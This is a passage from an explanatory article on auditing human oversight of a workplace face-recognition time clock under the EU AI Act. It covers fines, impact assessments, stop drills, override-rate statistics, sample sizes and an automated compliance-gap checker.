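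Workers' representatives have the weakest position under the AI Act, which entitles them to notice of the system but not to see its logs or to have it tested. National law may give them more rights. German works councils, for instance, can bring in an expert when they have to assess an AI system. An employer can also hire an auditor voluntarily, but the auditor will need the vendor's cooperation, so the purchase contract should include a right to run tests.

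### Fines and fundamental rights impact assessments

A provider whose product does not comply with Article 14, or an employer that neglects its duties under Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, such as reading workers' emotions at clock-in, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the list of breaches in Article 99.

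For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and a limited turnover or balance sheet. If the warehouse were an independent company with a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine under Article 26 would be €1.2 million.

*Article 27* of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, and from private entities that provide public services, for most systems listed in Annex III. It also covers anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Since the duty depends on who uses the system, a private hospital that uses a face-scanning time clock to flag late nurses would probably need an assessment,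 while a private warehouse with the same terminal would not.

Besides the oversight measures, the Article 27 assessment must cover the people affected, the specific risks to them and how complaints are handled. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. Since July 2026 it may reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment. Breaching Article 27 does not carry the €15 million fine, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law. The assessment is useful to an auditor mainly as a written description of the oversight to compare with what happens at the gate.

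### Checklists and empirical tests

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect tests of oversight to range from simple checklists to empirical studies. A checklist would ask whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. An empirical test would give overseers a system to monitor and measure whether they notice its errors, intervene when necessary and override the results that should be overridden.

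Checklists are easy to use, but the warehouse could meet all three requirements with a training slide and a button that leaves 300 blanks in payroll. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can write a complete list, because each requirement can always be divided into more specific ones, such as how long a supervisor may review cases without a break. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the checklist.

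Empirical tests measure whether oversight works in practice, but they take time and need people who know how to run user studies. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, or in the same one after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements are also hard to measure. Fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy at the same time, and there is no agreed test of whether someone "understands" a system's limits.

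Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong, since supervisors who confirm every refusal may have complete training records. Running at least a small empirical test every time would be safer. This is feasible for a time clock because there is usually a right answer to a question such as whether a worker was at the gate at 07:58.

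Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any oversight afterwards as the best possible. The warehouse can prevent this by agreeing on pass marks with the workers' representatives before the audit. The figures in this plan are hypothetical.

| Step | Pass mark agreed beforehand | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct 30 contested records from the logs | At least 28 agree with the other evidence | 10 hours |
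| Stop a terminal during a shift | Stopped within two minutes, no blanks in payroll | 1 hour |
| Give supervisors 80 cases with known answers | At least 80% right on genuine workers and on impostors | 4 hours |
| Trace 20 corrections into payroll | All reach the next payslip | 5 hours |
| Compare groups of workers | No group loses pay at more than twice the overall rate | 8 hours |

The whole audit would take 28 hours, or three and a half working days. After a change, the employer could repeat only the affected steps, such as the payroll step after a new payroll program or the supervisors' cases after a change of staff.

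### Reconstructing contested records

The auditor starts with 30 disputed attendance records. For each case, she first looks only at the system log, the attendance record and any correction entries, and writes down when the worker arrived, why the check failed, who could have corrected the result and whether pay changed. She then reads the supervisor's explanation, the worker's complaint and the scanner logins. If she read the explanation first, she might use it to fill gaps in the log without noticing.

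She should choose some further cases from payroll, starting with deductions that nobody disputed. An unexplained deduction can reveal a check that the terminal never logged, which a sample from the log can't do. Before relying on any entry, she should also compare the log's hash chain with the links that the union or another outsider holds.

### Timing a stop

For the stop drill, the auditor tells the early-shift supervisor, without warning, that the terminal's threshold is wrong. She then measures how long the terminal keeps making match decisions and how long it takes for the first worker to use the fallback. After the next trial payroll run, she checks whether anyone who arrived during the drill has a blank entry.

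If 300 workers arrive in half an hour, ten pass the terminal every minute, so a supervisor who spends four minutes looking for the right menu leaves 40 more entries to review. One failed drill is enough to reveal a defect. The auditor should repeat the drill on the night shift with a deputy in charge, because a success shows only that one supervisor could stop that terminal on that day, and the most experienced supervisor is the least likely to have trouble.

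### Known errors and the override rate

The override rate is low if the terminal is accurate, but also if it makes many mistakes and supervisors rarely correct them. An employer therefore can't use a low rate alone to prove that its terminal is accurate. The table compares two hypothetical sites, leaving impostors aside.

| In one month | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 22,000 | 22,000 |
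| False rejections | 22 | 220 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides as a share of all checks | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| False rejections that supervisors override | 91% | 9% |

Both sites have the same override rate, but 2 genuine workers are still refused at Site A and 200 at Site B. The last row distinguishes the two sites, but the employer cannot calculate it from the log alone because the log does not show which refusals were wrong.

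The auditor can estimate the share of false rejections that supervisors catch by giving the supervisors at each site 40 cases known to be false rejections. Supervisors at Site A would override about 36 of them, and those at Site B about 4. Even with 40 cases, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The auditor can also roughly estimate the month's total false rejections by dividing the month's overrides by the share caught. At Site B, 20 divided by 0.09 is about 220.

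A supervisor who accepts everyone would score 100% on those 40 cases. The auditor therefore needs another 40 in which the terminal correctly refused someone, for example because a volunteer tapped a colleague's badge. The second set also helps the auditor interpret a high override rate, which can come from a poor terminal or from a supervisor who accepts everyone.

The test cases have to resemble real ones. If the supervisors know most of the workers they normally review, they should know most of the volunteers too, or the test will understate their performance. Some cases should contain errors unrelated to faces, such as a test terminal whose clock runs seven minutes fast. The test cases should not affect anyone's pay.

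The auditor can also take a random sample of real refusals that supervisors upheld and look for evidence that the workers were on site. This takes longer, but it does not depend on how realistic the test cases are.

### Following corrections to the payslip

The auditor then selects 20 past corrections and checks whether each appeared on the payslip and whether the employer withdrew any warning based on the old entry. She also notes how many days each worker waited for the money.

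If all 20 corrections arrived, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. To get the 95% upper limit down to about 1%, she would need 300 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. A convenient approximation for any number of trials without a failure is to divide 3 by that number.

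The sample should include corrections made before and after payroll closed, and corrections for night shifts, overtime and agency workers. Repeating the same test correction 300 times would not give 300 independent trials, because a program that handles one copy correctly will probably handle them all correctly. Tracing 300 corrections by hand would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each, so it makes more sense for a program to compare all the year's corrections with the payslips and for the auditor to examine the mismatches.

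### Comparing groups of workers

Suppose the terminal wrongly refuses 1% of genuine checks in one group and 3% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 765 independent checks per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Smaller differences need far more data. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 checks per group.

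The 1,000 checks the warehouse records each day come from the same 500 workers, so they are not independent, and collecting 765 of them may not be enough. If failures are as concentrated as in the earlier example, where 20 workers each fail a quarter of their checks, the auditor needs about 200 workers in each group for a month's data to be enough. Collecting data for six months would lower that number only to about 190, because it adds checks but no new people. For a group of 40 workers, the auditor would do better to look at each person who fails often and find out why.

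The auditor should also compare override rates between the groups, along with the errors that remain after review, because equal override rates can be misleading. If supervisors correct 80% of false rejections in both groups, 0.2% of genuine checks in the first group and 0.6% in the second remain wrongly rejected, so the second group still loses pay three times as often.

Employers usually know workers' age and sex, but not their ethnicity. The amended Act on EUR-Lex allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to detect bias and other data would not be enough. One condition is that no other party may access the data, which could make it hard to use an outside auditor. A test with volunteers who give their explicit consent may be simpler.

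### What software can find in the documents

Software can do part of the paperwork. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads companies' answers to compliance questionnaires and assigns each weakness to one of 20 types. Five concern human oversight: partial or absent measures; an inadequate interface; missing ways to disregard, override or reverse a result; no automatic notification; and overseers who lack information about the AI system. The program first looks for telling phrases in the answers, then uses a language model for ambiguous cases.

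Driouich and colleagues tested it on 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had marked 37 gaps. Its precision and recall imply that it found 32 of the gaps, missed 5 and raised 8 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.831, compared with 0.533 for GPT-4o given a few examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might narrow the difference. The test was also small, and only two of the nine systems had oversight gaps.

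The program made no errors in finding log retention periods below six months, which only requires comparing two numbers. Its F1 score was 0.68 for judging whether overseers had enough information. Such a tool could save an auditor hours of reading and direct her to the weak points, as long as nobody treats a report of no problems as proof of compliance. Driouich and colleagues warn of false assurance and want experts to review the output.

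The program assesses only what the company writes, so it may penalise candour. It reports a gap when an employer admits that its override function is "partially" in place, but may report none when an employer wrongly claims that the function is complete. Driouich and colleagues acknowledge that an interface's adequacy can be judged only on a running or tested system. If Site A and Site B both wrote that trained supervisors review every refusal and can override it, the program would have no basis for rating them differently.
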